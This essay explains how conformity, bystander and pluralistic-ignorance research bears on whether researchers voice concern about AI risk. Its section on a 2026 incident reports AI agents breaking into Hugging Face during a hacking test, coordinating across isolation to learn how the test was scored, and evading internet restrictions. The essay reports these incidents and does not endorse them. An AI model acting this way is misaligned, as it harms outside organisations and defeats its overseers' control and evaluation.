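# How Social Pressure and Community Norms Affect Whether Researchers and Funders Take Long-Horizon AI Risks Seriously

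## What it means to take a long-horizon AI risk seriously

A long-horizon AI risk is a possible severe harm from AI systems more capable than today's, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers disagree about how probable such harms are and whether anyone can do useful work on them before the systems exist. They form and voice these opinions among colleagues, employers, conference audiences and grant-makers, who can reward them for concern or for doubt. The same person may encounter both kinds of reward in one career. Social psychologists have studied this kind of pressure since the 1950s, mostly with tasks far simpler than forecasting.

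The word "long" causes some confusion. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI ethics used "long-term" for several different things: how advanced the AI system is, how far off its effects are, and how uncertain or extreme those effects are. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, and the AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when such AI arrives. Here, "long-horizon" refers to the capability of the system and the severity of the harm, so a harm that might come within three years can still qualify.

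### The parties, and how the subject moved

University researchers in machine learning and neighbouring fields depend on peer reviewers, hiring committees and their reputation in their discipline. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general models and employ many of the people best placed to judge them. The AI safety community consists of researchers, organisations and funders who work on severe risks from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Public research agencies pay for some of the work and philanthropies pay for much of the rest. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the Open Philanthropy Project as a funder that openly prioritised risks from advanced AI. These groups overlap. For example, a doctoral student may live on a philanthropic grant,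 spend a summer at a company and hope for a university post.

In the 2000s a few small institutes and online groups did most of the thinking about these risks, and few computer science departments took an interest. In 2016 a White House report on the future of AI discussed the long-term concerns raised by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone described two hostile camps. One called the long-term worry an overblown distraction from present harms, and some in the other replied that the long-term problems dwarfed the present ones. In 2023 the heads of the three companies named above signed a public statement that listed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety. As of 2026, the largest AI companies publish their own policies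 on catastrophic risk, and several governments run institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities. The disagreement continues, but companies and governments now employ people to work on these risks.

### Belief, speech and action

Taking a risk seriously means giving it a considered probability, being willing to discuss it openly, and letting it affect one's work or money. The probability can be low. A researcher who works through the arguments and settles on one in a thousand has taken the risk seriously as a matter of belief, unlike one who says ten per cent because that is the usual number at her workplace.

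People can believe a long-horizon AI risk is serious, say so, or work on it without doing the other two. Suppose a researcher, Ruth, runs a computer vision group at a university. She privately puts the chance of a permanent loss of human control this century at about 5 per cent. At lunch she calls the subject science fiction, because two senior colleagues do and one of them sits on her promotion committee. Two of her four doctoral students work on methods for supervising AI systems, because a philanthropy offered to pay for those posts and nobody offered to pay for others. Someone running an anonymous survey would count Ruth as worried, her lunch companions would think she dismisses the risk, and anyone reading a list of grants would take her for a safety researcher.

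All of these observers would have their facts right, but each would be wrong to treat one level as a measure of the rest. This mistake is especially easy to make with actions, because they seem to require sacrifice and therefore look sincere. Choosing a research topic, making a grant or resigning from a company can be a way of acting on a risk, but people also choose topics for the funding and resign because of a bad manager.

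### Two ways a group moves a judgement

The gap between what Ruth believes and what she says at lunch has a well-known laboratory counterpart. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and had them call out, in turn, which of three lines matched a given line. All but one were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the one real subject heard almost all of them before he spoke. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Asch's 123 subjects gave the group's wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of the critical rounds, although about a quarter of them never gave in.

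In interviews afterwards, the subjects gave different reasons for the same behaviour. Some had decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Some even came to believe the majority but kept reporting what they saw because they felt obliged to.

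In Asch's experiments, subjects gave wrong answers 3.6 per cent of the time against a single opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Adding more opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference. Unanimity mattered a great deal. When one other person in the room answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their level against a united group. Errors also fell, to 9 per cent, when Asch planted a dissenter who chose a line even further from the truth than the majority did.

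In one version of the experiment, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. The subject then gave in about as often as people who had faced a united majority from the start. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. We shouldn't assume the same percentages would hold in a research department, but they suggest that the first colleague to disagree in public changes the situation more than the fifth.

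In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* separated two processes that the line experiment mixes together. Normative influence is going along with others to gain their approval or avoid their disapproval. Informational influence is going along with them because one takes their judgement as evidence about the world. Purely normative influence leads a person to say something she does not believe, whereas informational influence changes her mind, and can do so even when it comes from an opponent she has no wish to please.

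Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, with 101 students at New York University, varied the social stakes. Each subject had 24 chances to follow a wrong answer. Subjects made 7.08 errors on average when face to face with three confederates, and 5.92 when partitions hid everyone and they answered by pressing buttons. Deutsch and Gerard then kept the partitions but told other subjects that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, about half of all chances. Following the others when they were wrong hurt the team's chances of winning, yet seven of the fifteen people in this condition said they felt obligated to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. Deutsch and Gerard didn't think the prize had made teammates seem more careful and so more believable, since strangers in both conditions had the same reason to try.

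In a further variation, subjects behind partitions wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper before the others' answers appeared. They made about 1.4 errors instead of 5.92. Those who wrote on a pad and wiped it clean after each round made 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that social expectations, which can undermine independent judgement, can also support it if the group expects people to stand by what they saw.

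These results come from American students in the 1950s and may not hold as strongly today. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) analysed 133 studies from 17 countries that used the line task, and found that conformity in the United States had declined since Asch's day. Some attempts to repeat the experiment in Britain and Canada had found little or no effect. But *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) recorded errors in 33 per cent of critical answers among students in Bern. The same students also answered political questions, which are closer to AI risk than the line task is because they can't be settled by measurement. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects agreed that they should, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap across five questions was 38 percentage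 points.

The Bern subjects answered aloud, so the gap may reflect only what they were willing to say. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, recorded students' private opinions about the firing of a famous football coach at their university, before and after a discussion in which everyone else opposed them. A third of the students in the discussions changed their opinion because of information that reached them through the group, while a tenth responded only to social pressure and another tenth only to information. The discussion condition had 34 students, so a tenth is three or four people. Mallinson and Hatemi call it compliance when someone goes along to be accepted, which need not change what the person believes. They count a real change of belief only when someone accepts what the group has told them. The result suggests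 that a group can change private opinion when it also provides information, but the sample is too small to give a reliable figure for how often.

### When agreeing is good sense

Yielding to a group can still be reasonable. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that a person with closed eyes might safely stake his life on what a unanimous group reports seeing, and they compared other people's judgement to the reading of an instrument that has proved reliable. If a chemist's eight competent colleagues all read the same number off a gauge and she reads a different one, she ought to look again. Likewise, a newcomer to an AI safety organisation may reasonably raise her estimate of the risk after talking to people who have read about it for ten years, and a newcomer to a sceptical department may reasonably lower hers for the same reason. An observer could not tell either of them from someone who changed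 her estimate to be accepted by the group.

This difficulty affects the whole subject, and uncertainty makes it worse. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects followed the group somewhat more often when the lines had been taken away and they had to judge from memory. Those who began with the memory rounds made more errors overall than those who began with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12), perhaps because giving in on a hard question made it easier to give in on an easy one. Forecasts about AI resemble the memory rounds in their uncertainty. But Deutsch and Gerard also proposed, without data, that people should trust others less when they can see that the question is hard for everybody. If they are right, researchers thinking about AI risk are more strongly drawn to their colleagues' opinions than people judging lines are, and often have less reason to follow them.

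The number of colleagues who hold a view can also mislead. Eight people who each examined an argument provide more evidence than a group of eight in which seven followed the first. In Asch's conformity experiments, many of the subjects who gave in to the majority did so even though they suspected that the others were merely following the first speaker.

### A test for both directions

One way to test whether a view depends on social approval is to ask whether it would change if the social reward changed and the evidence did not. Suppose that Ruth's senior colleagues retire and their successors admire safety research. If she stops calling the subject science fiction without having read anything new, she had been saying it for approval, though her private estimate of 5 per cent may not change. The same test applies if she had instead joined a safety organisation where her friends thought 5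 per cent complacent, and had begun to say 30. If she went back to 5 after changing jobs, with no new evidence, she had been saying 30 for approval and had never estimated the risk to be that high.

Both camps need a test of this kind, because each has an explanation for why the other is mistaken. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, catalogued arguments for doubting the danger and sorted them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes the doubters are wrong. To their credit, they declined to guess at the sceptics' motives. Doubters who call the worry a distraction make a similar assumption. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. That is an argument about whether work done now can be useful, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what his colleagues think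 of it.

The closest laboratory equivalent of the test is a variation that Asch (1956) ran with 14 subjects in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. Each arrived "late" and wrote down his answers while the majority answered aloud. He saw the same lines and heard the same voices as subjects who spoke their answers, so the only difference was that his answers were less public. The error rate was 12.5 per cent for written answers, against 36.8 per cent for spoken ones, so about two-thirds of the conformity disappeared. The sample was too small for Asch to establish the difference statistically, and nearly all of these subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with the group's answers.

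Deutsch and Gerard's partitions reduced errors by only about a sixth, though many of their subjects did not realize that they were anonymous. The two results differ too much to give a general figure for how much conformity comes from wanting approval. But they fit Bond's argument in *Group Size and Conformity* (2005), a review of 125 such studies, that normative influence is stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence is stronger when they answer privately.

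A weaker test is to change the reward for accuracy. Franzen and Mader paid some subjects one Swiss franc for each line they judged correctly, and errors fell from 33 to 25 per cent. Asch told 11 subjects that he would measure the lines in front of everyone at the end, and errors stayed at 36.7 per cent. The prospect of being proved wrong later seems to affect people much less than having to disagree with others in the room, which is discouraging for a field whose forecasts may take decades to check.

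The test is harder to apply outside the laboratory. Asking people does not work well, since all of Asch's subjects who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. Between the 2000s and 2026, AI systems became far more capable and concern about them became far more respectable, so a researcher who changed her mind in those years may have been responding to either. The useful cases are those in which only the evidence or only the social pressure changed, such as a signed and an anonymous answer from the same person, or statements made shortly before and shortly after leaving an employer. Even a clear result bears only on why someone holds or voices a view. Ruth could be saying 30 per cent to please her friends, and it could still be the better estimate.

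## Fear of looking alarmed, and the fire-alarm argument

People sometimes ignore a possible danger to themselves when others in the room ignore it too. Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students fill in questionnaires while white smoke came into the room through a vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three who didn't know about the smoke beforehand, and the rest each sat with two confederates, who glanced up at the smoke and went back to their forms.

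Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent of those with the two calm confederates did. Someone reported it in only three (38 per cent) of the eight groups of three real subjects. One of those 24 people reported it within four minutes, before the room became unpleasant, and two more did before the experiment ended.

If three people in a room each behaved as they would alone, each would fail to report the smoke with a probability of 0.25, and all three would fail with a probability of 0.25 cubed, or about 0.016. At least one person would therefore report it in over 98 per cent of groups, far more than the 38 per cent observed.

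This calculation assumes that the three people react independently. They may not, since they all see the same smoke, and if one mistakes it for steam, the others may too. But even if all three always reacted identically, 75 per cent of groups should have reported it. On that assumption, three or fewer of the eight groups would report it about 3 per cent of the time. Being with others probably did make people less likely to report the smoke, but eight groups are too few to determine by how much.

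### Hidden fear or no fear

The result with the confederates is easier to explain. A student who sees two people look at the smoke and carry on has some reason to think it is harmless. Katja Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field, finds this result unsurprising. She thinks a person surrounded by actors who claimed to have thought about advanced AI and found it safe would probably stop worrying too. In the groups of real subjects, however, nobody knew anything that the others didn't.

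One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think that most others do not. In this account, each student suspects a fire, tries to look calm to avoid seeming panicky, and takes the other two students' calm as a sign that there is no fire. Grace uses the term "fear shame hypothesis" for the broader idea that people hide caution because they expect others to judge them for being afraid.

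The subjects' own reports do not fit this explanation well. Those who stayed all said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that calm companions lead people to interpret the smoke as harmless in the first place. Grace does not take the reports as strong evidence against fear shame, because someone reluctant to look scared may find a harmless explanation unusually convincing.

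The two explanations call for different remedies. Students who were hiding their fear needed only permission to leave, while students who had come to believe it was steam needed better evidence. Similarly, Ruth, who only pretends to think that AI risk is science fiction, might speak up if her colleagues became more welcoming, but a colleague who sincerely thinks so would not.

Students in groups were also slower to notice the smoke in the first place. Students alone typically noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley attributed this to manners, since people among strangers keep their eyes on their own work to avoid staring.

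Another experiment by the same two psychologists is harder to explain by fear of looking alarmed. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. The supposed listeners couldn't see how the student responded, so they couldn't judge the student for panicking.

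The usual explanation for the bystander effect is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, lists it alongside social inhibition, the hesitation that comes from other people's presence and passivity. A computer scientist who believes that advanced AI is dangerous may do nothing, even if she wouldn't be embarrassed to speak up, because she assumes that safety researchers are dealing with the problem.

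Psychologists have confirmed the general bystander effect many times. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident*, a virtual reality study, cites a meta-analysis of 105 studies by Fischer and colleagues. But that analysis concerned emergencies where a victim faced immediate danger. In the smoke experiment, the only people at risk were the bystanders themselves.

There is much less evidence that the smoke result itself replicates. Grace found a film of a rerun in which a woman alone jumps up to investigate, while people seated among actors stay where they are. Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the film, told her that the participants were real but that his team never wrote the experiment up. He also recalled running groups of three real subjects and said people were always slower in company. A reader of Grace's essay searched for published replications and found none.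 The 38 per cent figure, which matters most for the argument about AI, appears to come only from the original eight groups.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded one of the first institutes to work on AI risk, applied the smoke experiment to AI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He was answering people who wanted to postpone safety work until artificial general intelligence (AGI) was closer.

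The first premise is that people hide their concern because they are afraid of looking foolish, but believe they are hesitating because they are unsure whether there is a fire. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people readily leave a building when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is a better sign of fire. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they would hesitate more at the alarm than at the smoke.

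The second premise is that an alarm works by creating common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Someone who gets up when the bell rings knows that the others have heard it and know that she has too, so she can leave without losing face.

The third premise is that nothing will serve as a fire alarm for AGI before it exists. Yudkowsky argued partly from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. A researcher who doesn't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years off or two, and people outside the leading project know even less.

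Yudkowsky also argued that people can always dispute what an achievement means. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could win at chess without general intelligence. He thought AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, used more general methods, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

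Yudkowsky cited a survey as evidence that experts had no real model of the future. Some researchers were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached even odds after 121 years. Others were asked the same question about every task, and their forecast reached even odds after 44 years. He thought the researchers were giving answers that sounded respectable. The gap suggests that their forecasts were unstable, but different wording can change a forecast without any social pressure.

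Yudkowsky concluded that people should act without waiting for an alarm, and he suggested a way for them to check their own motives. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years but feels too uncertain to do anything. She should imagine that everyone else gives it the same chance and agrees on the right response to those odds. If acting would then feel much easier, he argued, uncertainty about the date was not what had stopped her. He added that anyone who waits for such agreement will join when the problem is no longer neglected and help is worth less.

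This exercise is useful, but it doesn't isolate embarrassment. The person imagines that everyone agrees on the response as well as the date, and that agreement would be some evidence that the response was right. The person could feel surer for that reason alone. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the exercise mixes informational influence with normative influence.

The conclusion also depends on the present evidence justifying action, and the three premises give no reason to think it does. Yudkowsky borrowed a reason from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start preparing today. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that AGI is coming and thinks it is far off, but it does not help with someone who doubts that AGI is coming.

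### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and tentatively accepted that people hide their fear. She denied that groups usually overcome this through alarms, even in fires. In Abrams's film, people placed among actors stay in their seats while a smoke alarm rings. In a second filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, and moved quickly once a fire warden told them to leave.

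She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. According to Ed Galea, an evacuation expert, diners who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms but felt they had time to finish eating. Grace was not sure how well supported this explanation is.

Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and the film again used actors. She also collected social media posts by people who were ignoring alarms, but a reader pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills. Still, the examples weaken Yudkowsky's second premise. If people know that others sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm cannot make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

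Grace thinks alarms mostly help in simpler ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they let a nervous person point to something other than her own sense of smell. In a university dormitory they also carry authority, because staff will insist that students leave, which makes it more awkward to stay. None of these effects requires everyone to be convinced at once. For example, a researcher worried about AI can mention a survey of experts or a surprising new model, and her colleagues will be a little less likely to attribute her worry to temperament.

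According to Grace, groups usually respond to danger through a gradual exchange. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says yes, and a third goes to look. With each remark, people test how the others will react, and their concern rises or falls with the answers. Grace once heard a very loud bang while standing with colleagues in a foreign city. The group remarked on it, joked about bombs and moved on to other subjects, while she secretly looked it up on her phone.

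The story contains some of the embarrassment Yudkowsky described. But Grace suspects that the jokes were also a way of raising the subject, and that a serious answer to one might have led to a serious conversation. Likewise, a researcher who would never mention extinction at work may wonder aloud whether someone could misuse image recognition, and go further the next time if nobody laughs. Grace accepts that such exchanges tend to understate danger. In her model, people still act when others are watching, but less and later than they should.

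Her third objection is that people have dealt with other risks without any single alarm. She offers several cases:

- **The ozone layer.** In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying ozone, and national bans followed. Smaller groups had presumably been worried enough to investigate before that.
- **Recombinant DNA.** A few scientists worried about some early experiments in combining genes from different organisms. Concern grew until researchers met at the Asilomar conference, and other scientists opposed them to the end.
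- **Climate change.** Many people became concerned, though Grace knows of no single event that persuaded them.
- **Nuclear weapons.** Hiroshima looks like the clearest alarm of all, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Grace says that she knows too little about this case to lean on it.

These cases show that concern can spread on ambiguous evidence, but not that it spreads fast enough, and the cases that come easily to mind are likely to be ones in which people eventually acted. Grace's other example is AI itself. In a survey she helped run, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at about 5 per cent. She concluded that most of them saw a serious risk. A reader objected that someone can give a 5 per cent chance without regarding the risk as serious. The objection is correct,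 because a probability is only one of the three parts of taking a risk seriously.

Grace's last objection is that the groups may have been right. Three people who all doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence that it is harmless than one person does. Perhaps people are too jumpy when alone, and embarrassment in a group usefully restrains them. Experiments cannot easily settle this, because the danger is never real. The smoke in the original study did not come from a fire, so the students who decided there was no fire were correct.

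This objection is weaker for the smoke experiment than for AI. A group has better information than its members only if they share what they know, and these students mostly kept their eyes on their forms. Reporting the smoke would also have taken only a short walk, which even a small chance of fire justified. A false alarm about AI could waste careers and large sums of money, so the case for a group restraining its members is stronger there.

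### Leaving as a bid for others to follow

Grace came to doubt that fear is the main thing people hide. She listed dozens of actions that are hard to do in front of others although nobody would think them fearful, such as wearing a cape in public. She thinks it would feel awkward to walk out on a roomful of people with questionnaires even to collect hundred-dollar bills falling outside the window. She calls anyone who is hampered in any way by being observed "groupstruck". Fear shame would then be one kind of groupstruckness, and perhaps not a very important kind.

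She considered several explanations, including a general dislike of looking weird and a wish to avoid making a scene. In the most developed one, when people feel that they are doing something together, one person's leaving is a proposal that they all go. By ordinary social rules the others should follow if the person has enough status, so the proposal is also a claim to status, and everyone sees whether it succeeds. Someone who only wants to get away from the smoke, without claiming any status, has no good option.

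This account and fear shame make opposite predictions about a student who announces that she is going outside because she is an unreasonably cautious person. If people are ashamed of fear, saying this should make it harder to leave, because she is admitting the fear she wants to hide. If people are afraid of making a failed bid, it should make leaving easier, because she has made clear that nobody needs to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would be easier, but she had no data.

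An experimenter could test this by telling some groups that anyone may step out for any reason, and others that nervous people may step out whenever they like. Under the bid account, both announcements should work about equally well, since neither asks anyone to follow. Under the fear-shame account, the second should work worse, because anyone who left would look nervous. Another test would be to replace the smoke with something attractive, like the falling money. If people in company ignored the money too, fear could not be the reason. Neither account explains the seizure experiment, in which the other listeners could not see whether the student had moved.

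Ruth could tell her colleagues at lunch that she is probably over-anxious, but that she would like one of her students to study how to supervise advanced AI. If the bid account is right, they won't object, because she has asked nothing of them. But if the fear-shame account is right, admitting her anxiety is the most embarrassing way to raise the subject.

The two accounts also differ on which way public discussion is biased. If people are ashamed of fear in particular, they are more worried about AI than they sound, and observers should assume more concern than they hear. If people simply find it hard to depart from their group, the bias depends on the group. In a safety organisation where everyone is alarmed, it would be awkward to say that the danger is exaggerated.

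Grace noticed something similar in politics, where a fear can become associated with one side, and people on that side are embarrassed to express it too mildly. She asked her Twitter followers, who are not a representative sample, which pressure they felt more often. A decent fraction said they felt pushed towards caution, but more said they felt pushed away from it. Her overall guess was that the pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger, and that many particular situations have a clear bias against caution.

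### The cost of having no alarm

One reader replied that Grace had proved half of Yudkowsky's case. The reader argued that if most risks come without an alarm, people facing them have no way to create common knowledge, which is a serious problem. The reader also saw little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster, and cited Covid-19, the Challenger space shuttle, Chernobyl and global warming as failures.

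The examples don't all support the point. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the rocket boosters argued against launching, and managers overruled them. The engineers were not too embarrassed to speak, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch, and common knowledge of their worries might not have given it to them.

Grace's essay offers a partial answer by proposing, among other remedies, that people build something like a fire alarm for AI. Long before any fire, somebody chose how much smoke should set off the alarm and made a rule that people must leave when it sounds, and they could do this without having to look frightened. In a footnote, Grace acknowledges that she is more worried about AI than most people are and suspects that society's coordinated response will come too late.

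The remaining disagreement is mostly about what an individual should do. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop waiting and act. Grace thought that people whose honest best guess is that nothing needs doing should not change their minds merely because no alarm is coming, since the lack of an alarm is not new evidence about the danger. She thought they should ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern in front of their present colleagues, and adjust their level of concern if so.

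### ChatGPT and the Hugging Face intrusion

Two events since Grace wrote provide a rough test of these ideas. The first was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone could try it, and its users knew that millions of others had too. This made what the technology could do close to common knowledge, but not whether it was dangerous.

Public discussion of AI risk changed quickly. In March 2023 thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The statement on extinction risk followed in May, and the British summit in November. Companies' behaviour changed less, and none of the leading ones paused. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, continued to dismiss the danger.

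Grace and her colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023, and both times the median private estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. This is consistent with fear shame, if researchers had been worried all along and ChatGPT made it respectable to say so. But the year by which they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Someone who thinks the same danger is thirteen years closer has a good reason to speak up, even if embarrassment never held her back.

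The second event is closer to what most people would call an alarm. In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that its own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) had probably done it during a test of their hacking ability. It described the incident in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

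METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. A worried reader could see this as an early loss of control, and a sceptical one as a badly secured test.

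OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected organisations. On 20 September another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause, and Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved its next model.

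Executives also began to speak differently. On 9 September, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

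Yudkowsky's narrow prediction holds up. Even after AI agents had attacked a real company, powerful people disagreed about whether to slow down, and it did not become common knowledge that they should. He also expected people to remain about as uncertain until very near the end, which is harder to reconcile with how much the discussion has changed since 2017, though he could reply that the end is now near. Grace's account better fits the sequence of short pauses and further incidents, and it fits Altman and Musk speaking up after Amodei did. But it would fit almost any gradual change, so these events support it only weakly.

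Neither event shows that people had been hiding their fear. OpenAI had a practical reason to stop and fix its systems, which had broken into another company and might do so again. Executives who ask for regulation may hope to influence rules they expect anyway, or to restrain their competitors.

Timing is weak evidence of cause here because so much else happened in the same weeks. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability on the company's scale. Either announcement could have prompted what executives said in September. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the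 intrusion, so it may not have been a response to that event.

Finding out whether the intrusion made concern easier to voice would require the same researchers' anonymous and public answers from both June and September. If their anonymous answers had stayed the same while their public ones became more worried, that would be good evidence that they had been holding back.

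## Wrong guesses about what colleagues believe

A researcher who worries about AI may keep quiet because she underestimates how many of her colleagues share her concern. Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers in a department privately think AI could cause a catastrophe this century, but each of the 60 believes that only about 25 do. This is called pluralistic ignorance. If it is occurring, a survey will find that more people are concerned than their colleagues guess.

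A department can be just as quiet if only 20 of the 100 are concerned and everybody knows it. In that case people honestly disagree, and there is no hidden majority. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and still others said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

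The 60 might also know that others share their view, and keep quiet because they fear for their careers or expect speaking up to achieve nothing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, described something similar. He said that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, these executives already know that some of their colleagues are afraid. However, he is a single witness who had just left in protest.

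People also tend to think their own view is more common than people who disagree with them think it is, which psychologists call false consensus. This can occur alongside pluralistic ignorance. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers are worried, and they guess on average that 35 are, while the other 40 guess 15. The gap between the two sides' guesses shows false consensus, and the overall average of 27, less than half the true number, shows pluralistic ignorance. Detecting false consensus requires comparing the two sides' guesses, because the average shows only whether the group as a whole guesses too high or too low.

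These differences affect what a department should do. If the 60 don't know about one another, publishing the true number could start them talking. Publishing it would change little if they already know, or if there are only 20 of them.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

The most direct test is a survey of people in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works on human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran it in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, and reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of the field's active authors they thought would agree. One reason they gave for asking was that an early-career researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important because she believes that the community does not value it and that reviewers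 will reject it.

Six of the results bear on pluralistic ignorance. The percentages leave out people who did not take a side.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| NLP researchers should give significant priority to understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks | 58% | 56% |
| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
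| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Existing techniques, scaled up, will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

The first two rows are evidence against the idea that researchers were hiding a widespread concern from one another. Only 36 per cent thought a catastrophe plausible, so anyone who believed that most colleagues did not think so was correct. Researchers also did not underestimate the size of this minority. Their guesses about AGI were two points too low, well within the expected error for a sample of this size.

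The survey did find wrong guesses on other questions. Two-thirds of respondents thought most of their field's research was dubious, but on average they guessed that just under half would say so. This comes closest to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, and the opinion is awkward to voice among colleagues. Respondents also underestimated agreement about revolutionary social change by 16 points, although their average guess was still a majority and the statement does not say that the change would be harmful. They overestimated how many of their colleagues had faith in scaling, which few did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models had given a false picture of what the field thought.

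The accurate guess about AGI is weak evidence that respondents knew what their colleagues believed. They chose one of five ranges (0–20 per cent, 20–40 per cent and so on), and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. If respondents had no idea and either picked the middle range or chose at random, the average would be about 50. That would be within 8 points of the truth on AGI and 33 points off on scaling, close to the actual scaling error of 30. The guess about catastrophe is better evidence of knowledge, since it averaged 37 rather than 50.

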